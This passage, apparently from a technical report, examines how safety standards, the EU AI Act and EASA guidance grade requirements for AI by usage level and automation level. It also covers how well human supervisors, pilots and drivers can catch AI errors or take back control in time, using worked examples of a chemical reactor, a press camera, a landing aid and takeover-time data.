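Measured human success rates are useful if the conditions they were measured under stay the same, which is hard to ensure when people supervise AI. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, inexperienced radiologists were right about four times as often when the AI's suggestion was correct as when it was wrong. An average over all cases would not be accurate for either situation, so a safety analysis needs the success rate when the AI is wrong. That rate may also differ between obvious and plausible errors.

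A reasonable compromise is to use STPA to find the failures that matter, test operators on each, and give no credit for failures they haven't been tested on. If 29 operators all catch a proposal based on a frozen sensor, the plant has evidence for a factor of 10 against frozen sensors, but not against proposals that look normal and ignore a new raw material. An update to the AI could change its errors or how much the operators trust it, and the plant would then have to repeat the test.

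## What do cross-industry standards and laws require?

None of the main cross-industry standards or laws specifies how much evidence a company needs about human supervisors at each level of automation. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires human oversight to match an AI system's autonomy, but leaves the details to manufacturers and to standards that are still in draft.

A law such as the AI Act binds companies from the day it applies. Published standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory, and draft standards can still change.

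### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469, the technical report on AI in functional safety, classifies AI by usage level, which describes the AI's role in relation to a safety function, and by technology class, which describes how far existing safety standards can deal with the technology. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. The usage levels below follow the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, and the examples apply them to the chemical reactor.

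| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A neural network that reads the sensors and activates the trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A diagnostic routine that looks for worn sensors in the trip |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the trip's program |
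| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | A tool that writes the diagnostic routine |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller whose mistakes make the trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it can't affect it | Delivery-planning software on an isolated computer |

AI belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods for the rest. In Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough.

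The class depends on what people can check, so the same technique can fall into different classes. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand is Class I. A formula learned from data can also be Class I if engineers later analyse and confirm its parameters. A deep neural network is more likely to be Class II or III, although the software libraries that run it can be Class I.

A camera that detects hands in a metal press is at level A1, because its output determines whether the ram stops. Its neural network is Class II if the manufacturer can find adequate ways to check it, and Class III otherwise.

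For Class II, TR 5469 suggests deriving separate acceptance criteria for the stages of collecting data, learning from it and producing outputs. The press manufacturer might require pictures of every type of glove in the factory, then a low miss rate for each type in a separate set of images, then a check that stops the press when the lens is dirty. These criteria must also fit a general test of acceptable risk, such as the French principle GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Under GAMAB, the camera may not miss more hands than the light curtain did.

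The system that proposes settings for the reactor's cooling valve is at level C if a separate trip protects the reactor. A wrong proposal can't disable the trip, but it can heat the reactor and make the trip act more often. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of level C.

An indirect effect of this kind can still be serious. In the earlier calculation without an operator, the reactor got too hot 0.1 times a year, the trip failed in 0.0002 of demands, and the company tolerated 0.00002 explosions a year. If wrong proposals doubled the number of dangerous situations, the result would be:

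0.2 × 0.0002 = 0.00004 explosions a year

This is twice the tolerated rate, although the trip works exactly as specified.

### What the classification requires

TR 5469 combines the levels and classes in a table. It has a separate row for each of the levels from A1 to C, but the entries in those rows are the same:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing risk reduction concepts | "Appropriate set of requirements" | No suitable methods known |
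| D | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts |

The press camera and the valve adviser therefore get the same entry if both are Class II, even though the camera may be the only thing protecting a hand and the adviser is backed up by a trip. According to a footnote, the company establishes the appropriate set itself, from existing risk reduction concepts and the literature that TR 5469 reviews. TR 5469 acknowledges that additional methods work better in some applications and usage levels than in others, but it sets no stricter minimum for A1 than for C.

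Level D is attractive to developers because existing methods are enough for every class. It also allows the AI to keep learning in service, whereas the table limits levels A1 to C to learning during development. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a tool that improves operators' awareness of where leaking hydrogen will spread, and notes both advantages.

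Operator-support tools make the boundary of level D hard to draw. The definition depends on whether AI can affect a safety function in the electronic safety system. Suppose a plant relies on an operator to ventilate the right room after a leak, and the operator uses an AI prediction to choose the room. A wrong prediction defeats that safeguard without affecting any electronic safety system, so a narrow reading of the definition would put the AI at level D. A company that counts the operator's response as a safeguard should treat the prediction as part of it.

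### The level of automation as a risk factor

Usage levels are different from levels of automation. The AI in a highly automated warehouse robot that drives without supervision could be at level C if a conventional scanner stops the robot before it hits anyone. The press camera is at level A1, although it performs one narrow task in a machine that a person feeds by hand.

Clause 8.2 of TR 5469 covers the level of automation, using the ISO/IEC 22989 scale. According to the clause, the level determines how much an operator can learn about the system's behaviour and how they can intervene. Highly automated systems can behave unexpectedly in ways difficult to detect and control. According to a note elsewhere in TR 5469, the level of automation is highly relevant to the classification, along with factors such as transparency, security and the complexity of the environment. But no rule converts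 a level of automation into a usage level, a class or a SIL, so a company that moves from conditional to high automation can't look up what else it has to do.

Clause 8.2 also discusses supervisors, which can be technical devices or people. A technical supervisor may not be feasible when decisions are highly complex or when a system has learned new behaviour. A human supervisor sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can add to it, as when a driver takes over because they can't see black ice. Both limits are likely to apply at once, because a person will often struggle to judge a decision that is too complex for engineers to write a check for, which was Bainbridge's point about supervising control computers. TR 5469 gives no method for estimating how much a human supervisor reduces the risk in such cases.

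Under clause 5.1, the method in TR 5469 also does not cover AI that provides information for users. A chatbot that answers a maintenance worker's questions about isolating a machine could cause an injury with one wrong answer, but the method does not cover it unless the chatbot also affects a safety function. The same is true of AI that advises a supervisor on when to intervene.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

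The successor to TR 5469 is a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, the notice of the original proposal from the British standards body BSI, the specification is needed because existing cross-industry standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI.

The project began as a single document. On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC deleted that project and registered Part 1, on requirements, as a new one. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. The committee ballot on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. When the hydrogen paper appeared, the series was still at the committee draft stage, so companies can't yet rely on its wording.

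According to DIN's German project listing, *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The scope doesn't mention levels of automation or human supervisors, though the final text could still cover them under "risk factors", as TR 5469 does. Part 1 is more likely to fill the other gap by giving companies with Class II technology a common set of requirements.

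### The third edition of IEC 61508

The draft of Part 1 of the new edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), applies to Class I software. It applies to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440, and it provides no route for Class III software. If the new edition is published before TS 22440 is finished, it will refer companies with Class II software to an unfinished document.

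The draft allows a SIL for hardware that runs software of any class, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a SIL 3 processor for a Class III network. The rating would mean that the processor seldom fails dangerously, but it would not show that the network recognises a gloved hand.

The draft recognises that a person can be part of a safety-related system but, according to a note, doesn't consider the related human factors requirements in detail. According to IEC's current description (2026), the edition's new requirements on AI, human factors and security are limited to hazard and risk analysis, and it otherwise refers to outside guidance. Analysts will have to consider people when looking for hazards, but designers still won't find a rule for how much credit to give a supervisor or how to test the supervisor.

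The edition is close to completion. Voting on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to the same listing, and IEC registered the final draft of Part 2, which covers hardware, on 29 May 2026.

IEC's requirements on human factors concern only one phase of an AI system's life, which falls short of what German experts had recommended four years earlier. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which more than 570 experts helped to write, identified 116 needs for standards and made six central recommendations. One was to consider humans as part of the system in every phase of its life. None called for safety requirements graded by level of automation.

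A more recent ISO/IEC project, *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*, will set requirements for how people and AI systems work together in organisations that use AI. It is at an early stage but could eventually cover staffing decisions.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is binding law on human oversight, but it does not yet apply to any system. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include AI used in hiring and education, and AI safety components in certain products. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

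The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act doesn't define levels of autonomy, and it isn't obvious what a higher level should require. It could call for closer supervision, or for the provider to limit what the system may do before a person reviews it. The second reading makes more sense for safety, because a limit on the system's authority works even if the supervisor is briefly distracted. The cap on each valve proposal, for example, gave the reactor operator time to respond. Adding supervisors would achieve little for a system that acts every second, because nobody would have time to approve each action.

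Article 14 also lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

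The safe-state requirement matters most for physical machines. A stop button on a press meets it easily, but one on a chemical reactor has to start a shutdown sequence that keeps the cooling running.

A much more specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Separate verification matters here for the same reason as in the weld inspection example.

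### Which systems the duty covers, and when

The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The new date for the duties depends on which annex of the Act covers the system, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
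|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case that depends on the EU Machinery Regulation, and this matters for the press camera. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. A plant could therefore run an older AI system for years without meeting Article 14.

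The duty only partly matches the physical danger. Annex III includes AI safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemical production. The same valve adviser could be high-risk in a gas network but not at a chemical plant, unless it counts as a safety component of a regulated product. Cars, aircraft, trains and ships come under Section B of Annex I, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take the article into account when it writes certain rules under those industries' own laws.

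### Standards on oversight

The details of Article 14 will come largely from standards. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standard remains voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show compliance in another way.

The draft European standard on human oversight is EN 18229-3, which BSI released for comment in July 2026 as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). As a draft, it has no legal effect.

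ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification published in 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems. It uses "controllability" to mean that a person or another external agent can intervene in the system, whereas ISO 26262 uses the word for how likely people are to avoid harm. TS 8200 addresses whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control passes between the controller and the system, what resources the transfer takes, and how the system should react to uncertainty during it. A car with a working "take over" button could be controllable under TS 8200 and still get the worst controllability class in ISO 26262 if few drivers would react in time.

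ISO/IEC 42105 is a separate project for guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Guidance only recommends practices, so by itself it wouldn't require a company to test its overseers.

| Document | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, not yet applicable | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Published | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Published | Voluntary |
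| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published | None, information only |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final draft | None yet |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Committee draft | None yet |
| EN 18229-3 | Draft for comment | None yet, but could support a presumption of compliance |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Still in development in 2025 | Voluntary guidance once published |

### Can people do what oversight rules expect?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms in government decisions, and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and shifting the blame for their errors to front-line staff.

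Green wrote about government decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices, but Boeing's assumption about pilots in the 737 MAX analysis had the same effect.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports part of his argument. It reports experiments in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't reliably prevent discrimination. The result shows that appointing a professional to review each decision isn't enough when the review gives that person no way to see the error. It doesn't prove that operators would miss physical dangers such as an overheating reactor, because those are easier to see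 in a single case than discrimination, which shows mainly in the pattern across many decisions.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that its main duty concerns design. The provider has to build a system that people can oversee effectively, and telling the customer to pay attention doesn't meet that duty. Article 9 of the Act sets an order of priority similar to the one in IEC 61508: reduce risks through design, then control those that remain, then provide information and training. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who gives the reactor operator six other units to watch would have trouble showing that the operator has that support.

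This reply answers the charge that the law simply blames the overseer. It is weaker on automation bias, where Article 14 requires only that the system enable people to remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticizes this approach and asks whether the law should regulate the risk of bias itself instead of requiring awareness of it. The paper also argues that the focus on providers neglects other causes, such as the setting in which people use the system. The earlier trial with AI-trained doctors gives some support to this criticism.

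*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out more demanding conditions. An effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. A stop button provides only the power. A reactor operator whose only temperature reading comes from the AI lacks the information, and one at the end of a long night shift may lack the self-control.

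Green proposed requiring institutions to justify the use of an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The AI Act could support a similar requirement. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance. If EN 18229-3 extended such tests to the overseers, "effectively" would have a measurable meaning. For the valve adviser, a provider might have to show that operators catch at least 90% of dangerous proposals. If the operators caught fewer, the provider would have to give them more time or better information, or reduce what the AI can do without them.

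## How does aviation scale its requirements?

Aviation has gone further than the AI Act in specifying what greater autonomy should require. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, grades an AI system separately by its role towards its users and by how much harm its failure could cause. The main guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024. It isn't law, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design.

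### The AI levels

EASA built its scale on the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. A system that only gathers or analyses information ranks lowest, and the level rises as a system's role extends to decisions and actions. Issue 02 describes Levels 1 to 3. EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators.

| Level | What the AI does | Person's authority | Example |
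|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Unaffected | Software that sorts sensor data the crew never sees |
| 1A Augmentation | Organises or predicts information for a person | Full | A display that outlines the runway in a camera image |
| 1B Assistance | Helps a person choose | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
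| 2A Cooperation | Acts under a person's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B Collaboration | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A Safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a person steps in after an alert | Limited | A drone fleet whose operator can end one drone's flight |
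| 3B Non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | A drone that nobody supervises |

Unlike a car's SAE level, which can change during a trip, a system's AI level is fixed. The developer classifies the system by the highest level it can reach and chooses the higher level when in doubt. The classification covers the whole task the system shares with its user. Otherwise, a filter that cleans up a camera image could count as highly autonomous just because nobody supervises it.

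The line between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear than it appears in the table. Under EASA's general rule, the user carries out every action at Level 1, while Level 2A includes systems that automatically carry out a person's decision. But under a note in Issue 02, a Level 1 system can take some actions automatically without affecting its classification. If a pilot accepts a suggested frequency and the radio then tunes itself, a developer could argue for either level.

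### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA separates Levels 2A and 2B mainly by how the person and the AI divide the work. The "allocation scheme" is the full set of tasks that either of them could do, and it is fixed at both levels. The "allocation pattern" is the set of tasks the AI has at a given moment. Designers define this pattern in advance at Level 2A, but it is dynamic at Level 2B.

In EASA's example, a system manages an aircraft's altitude. During cruise it may control only the speed, while in the initial climb it may also control the flaps, ailerons and thrust. This allocation of tasks is still predefined if the designers settled both versions beforehand. It becomes dynamic when the pilot and the AI can reassign tasks in response to events.

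| | Level 2A, cooperation | Level 2B, collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The person's own | Shared |
| Division of tasks | Predefined | Adjusted in real time |
| Decisions | The person can cross-check every one | The AI makes some with relative independence |
| Actions | The person can intervene in every one | The person can intervene in every one |
| Shared situation awareness | Not required | Required |
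| Communication | Feedback on decisions and actions | Essential, possibly in natural language |

Suppose a pilot and an AI co-pilot are flying a descent. The AI controls the speed with the throttles and airbrakes, and the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. Under EASA's principles, only one of them can have a given task at a time, so the pilot leaves the throttles alone. If the pilot then has to attend to a warning light, a Level 2B system could offer to take over attitude control too. A Level 2A system could do this only if its designers had planned for it.

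This flexibility could make mode confusion more likely. The pilot of Asiana flight 214 thought the autothrottle was controlling his speed when it wasn't. A pilot who has swapped tasks with an AI several times during a busy descent could make the same mistake, and would have no fixed list of modes to consult.

### Adjusting the objectives

The second grade is the assurance level, which for aircraft systems is called the development assurance level (DAL). A DAL sets how rigorous the development must be but doesn't give a failure probability for the software. It depends on the worst failure that an error could contribute to: catastrophic at DAL A, hazardous at B, major at C and minor at D. Air traffic management has a similar scale for software.

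Chapter D of Issue 02 lists about 130 objectives and adjusts them by AI level and assurance level. Some apply at every AI level from 1A to 2B, while others start at 1B or 2A or apply only at 2B. Depending on the assurance level, the developer must meet an objective, must meet it with independence, or may choose whether to meet it. The table paraphrases four objectives and shows where they apply under EASA's rules and definitions.

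| Objective | Where it applies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SA-01: assess safety, including failures specific to machine learning | All AI levels and assurance levels | EASA always requires the full trustworthiness analysis |
| ET-02: ensure the system creates no risk of over-reliance | All AI levels and assurance levels | It belongs to the same analysis |
| LM-04: put a numerical limit on how much performance can drop on new data | Higher assurance levels, apparently optional at DAL D | EASA accepts some techniques at DAL D that can't yet meet it |
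| HF-09: let the person and the AI change who does what | Level 2B | Only Level 2B has a dynamic division of tasks |

As with SILs and SAE levels, the two scales are largely independent. A runway display is only Level 1A, but a display error in fog could still cause a crash.

EASA doesn't yet accept machine learning in the most critical roles. Models trained on labelled examples can't be part of DAL A or B items, and models trained without labels are limited to DAL D. Designers can't lower the assurance level of an item inside an AI component. The model has to be frozen when EASA approves it, so it can't keep learning in service. EASA says it limits criticality because experience is limited, and it intends to revisit those limits.

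ET-02 is hard to verify as written, like the rule that clinicians must not rely too heavily on a diagnosis system. A more useful requirement would set a maximum share of wrong outputs that pilots may accept in a realistic test.

### A landing aid as adviser and as pilot

Suppose a camera and a neural network recognise the runway and check whether the aircraft is lined up with it. At first, the system only advises the pilot to continue or abandon the landing. This is Level 1B, because two options are enough for the advice to count as decision support. The manufacturer then connects the system to the autopilot, so that the system decides whether to continue and lands the aircraft itself. This is Level 2A as long as the pilot can monitor and override it at any time.

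Both versions need a safety assessment, suitable training data and a definition of the conditions in which the system works. The automatic version also needs:

- a way for the pilot to intervene in every decision and action
- feedback on what the system has decided and what it is doing
- explanations that arrive early enough for the pilot to judge an action before it is too late
- an alert and a plan for recovery if the system fails partway through the landing
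- more often, a monitor that can switch to a conventional backup system, because EASA considers such protection more likely to be necessary at higher AI levels

The assurance level may rise as well, because a wrong output now moves the aircraft directly. How far it rises depends on what the developer assumes about the pilot. The decision to land or go around often comes at 200 feet. On a standard three-degree approach at 137 knots, the aircraft descends about 12 feet per second, so the time left before it reaches the ground is:

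200 ÷ 12 ≈ 17 seconds

An aircraft keeps sinking briefly after the pilot starts a go-around, so the pilot has less time to notice an error and react. In Boeing's simulator, one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS.

If the developer assumes that pilots will react in time, it might classify the failure as major, which leads to DAL C. If it assumes that some won't, the failure is at least hazardous and leads to DAL B, which EASA doesn't currently accept for machine learning. This assumption could therefore determine whether the system can be certified, so EASA should ask for tests with pilots who don't expect a failure.

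### Human factors at Level 2

EASA already covered operational explainability, meaning explanations for the person using the system, in its guidance for Level 1. While writing the Level 2 objectives, it added a much wider set on human factors:

- **Explanations:** The user can judge whether an automatic decision or action is appropriate and can ask for more detail. The timing depends on how urgent the situation is.
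- **Situation awareness:** The system builds its own picture of the situation, strengthens the user's picture and helps the two stay aligned. It asks the user to cross-check decisions when procedures require it.
- **Communication:** A system that uses speech detects possible misunderstandings, resolves them and avoids interrupting other conversations. The user can turn speech off. A system that reads gestures ignores accidental ones.
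- **Error management:** The design makes user errors less likely, tolerates those that still occur, and helps the user detect and correct them.
- **Failure management:** The system diagnoses its own failure, proposes a solution and helps the user carry it out.

The objectives for shared awareness and two-way communication matter most at Level 2B, where the person and the AI rely on the same understanding of the situation. The diagnosis objective addresses a problem like the one the Air France 447 crew faced when they had to work out from confusing warnings what had failed. But a system can diagnose only the failures it detects, so a network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway with high confidence would not report a failure.

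Under another objective, the system should detect poor decisions by the user when time is short, then alert and assist the user. The AI therefore checks the pilot who supervises it. This could catch errors by tired crews, but a false alert seconds before landing might also persuade a pilot to abandon a correct decision. A fair test would count both the errors caught and the correct decisions abandoned.

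### The problem of proving coverage

Much of the engineering work goes into showing that a model performs well throughout its operational design domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps and suggests dividing it into small boxes and checking how much data each contains. The paper calls this a significant engineering hurdle when the domain has many dimensions.

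The landing aid's domain might have six parameters: distance, height, sideways offset, visibility, sun angle and runway surface. Dividing each into ten ranges gives a million (10⁶) boxes. Twelve parameters would give 10¹² boxes, far more than any programme could cover with test flights.

Tests alone therefore can't settle the question. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points to mathematical proof as an alternative. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, but someone must first state the property precisely. That is easier for avoiding another aircraft at a known position than for recognising a runway in a photograph.

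EASA allows "safety risk mitigation" to make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not for a missing safety assessment. One example is a monitor that checks the model's output and hands over to a conventional system when necessary. Like any other backup, the monitor must be sufficiently independent of the model.

### From guidance to rules

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The draft responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14. The consultation ran for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to the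 rules for each part of aviation.

How much existing regulation has to change depends on the AI level. In Issue 02, EASA expected no changes to EU product certification rules for Levels 1A to 2A, but thought Level 2B might require some. Level 3 conflicts with the current approach to maintenance, in which a person signs to release an aircraft for service. EASA expects a Level 3 system to reverse this, withdrawing an aircraft only when it finds a problem. If the system missed a crack, the aircraft would stay in service by default.

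On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3. In its announcement, EASA (2026) described operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August. In its September conference paper, EASA still called the document "proposed" and warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a person. According to the post, EASA intends both kinds to satisfy Article 14.

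Remote oversight, like a reactor alarm controlled by the AI model, can fail because a model that misjudges the situation may raise no alert. Delegated oversight can avoid this if the second system has its own sensors. It is less clear that a machine can provide human oversight in the sense of Article 14.

The post also describes a proposal to credit AI systems for a "net safety benefit". EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. Developers could gather evidence by running the system on real flights in "shadow operations".

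Shadow operations can support claims about major failures better than claims about hazardous ones. Guidance for large aircraft allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one about once in 10 million. To show a rate with 95% confidence, a system needs about three times that many hours without a failure:

major: 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 hours
hazardous: 3 × 10 million = 30 million hours

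A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would reach the first figure in one year and the second in a hundred. Shadow operations also can't test for over-reliance if the crew doesn't see or use the system's output. The system could perform well in every shadow flight and still make pilots less attentive once they start using it.

### Disagreement over authority

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants human operators to remain the sole decision-makers. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable and worries that an AI might invent an answer outside its design domain without telling the user.

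EASA partly answers this in the same article. The proposal initially limits how critical AI systems can be, bars them from learning during operation, and requires operators to understand the systems' limits and be able to intervene. These measures reduce the harm an AI could do but don't settle who should decide. Level 2B gives the AI partial authority by definition, so the pilots' position would rule it out even for a system with a perfect record.

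The association also wants AI to meet the same standards as every other aircraft system. A net safety benefit credit would be hard to reconcile with this, because it could give an AI system a lower assurance level than its possible failures would normally require. EASA could reply that refusing a system that prevents more accidents than it causes would also lead to deaths. That argument depends on evidence of the benefit, which is hardest to gather for the rarest accidents.

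Industry representatives in the article are less critical. The training company CAE welcomes high-level requirements that don't depend on a particular technology. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advises other schools to focus on Level 1 for now, because he understands that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. EASA wrote in 2024 that existing technology might be enough for Levels 1 and 2A, but that Level 2B and above would probably need breakthroughs in communication and reasoning.

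The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) description of AI is closer to the pilots'. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* advises against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people remain responsible. EASA's virtual co-pilot, with shared goals and situation awareness, fits that description poorly. The FAA also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which changes in use. A landing aid with a fixed model would be learned AI whether it advised the pilot or landed the aircraft, so this distinction can't replace EASA's levels for deciding what the pilot needs.

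## Can a driver take back control in time?

A driver may be reading a message when the car requests a takeover and has probably never practised one, whereas a pilot who breaks off an automatic landing has trained for it and is already watching the approach. The UN rule for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. Drivers in experiments respond in just under three seconds on average, but that average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take or how well anyone drives after taking over. A car with only driver assistance may not request a takeover at all, because the rules are written for a driver who is already watching.

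### From request to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h when it detects that the lane markings end ahead. It sounds a takeover request while the driver is reading on a phone. The driver then has to:

1. hear the request and recognise it
2. look up at the road
3. put down the phone and move hands and feet to the controls
4. work out where the other vehicles are and why the car needs help
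5. choose a response and steer or brake
6. bring the car under steady control

The steps overlap, and researchers usually stop timing at the fifth. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters typically detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. The time until drivers put their hands on the wheel is a poor substitute, because they get ready physically almost by reflex, in about the same time across situations, while the time they need to understand the situation varies much more.

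The last step, stabilising the steering, can take far longer than the others. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to do this after automated driving. At 120 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

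To find out what makes people slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
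| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time, because they first check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. A long takeover time can therefore reflect care as well as slowness. Holding a phone does slow drivers down, and Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent. They found no consistent effect of age on takeover time.

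Practice effects suggest that the published average takeover times are too low for ordinary driving. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. An owner who has to take over only twice a year gets little such practice. Nearly all the experiments also used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone.

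Takeover times on real roads have been shorter, but the cars were being tested by trained drivers whose job was to watch the road. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds describes differences between group averages, not between individual drivers. For individuals, one of the experiments in the review by Liang and colleagues is more useful. Its participants were reading when a request came that wasn't urgent. Younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79, and older drivers took 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, which a log-normal curve can approximate. Fitting one to these figures gives the share of drivers who have not yet responded:

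| Time since the request | Younger drivers | Older drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 33% | 50% |
| 7 seconds | 5% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Experiments often give drivers seven seconds to take over, but by this estimate that would be too short for one in 12 older drivers who were reading. Ten seconds brings both groups close to the 99% success rate that ISO 26262 associates with its easiest controllability class. However, success here means only that a driver has made a first input, and the curve is least reliable for the slowest responses. Experiments also tend to leave out people who never respond, and these drivers were all awake.

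### Why a fast response can be a bad one

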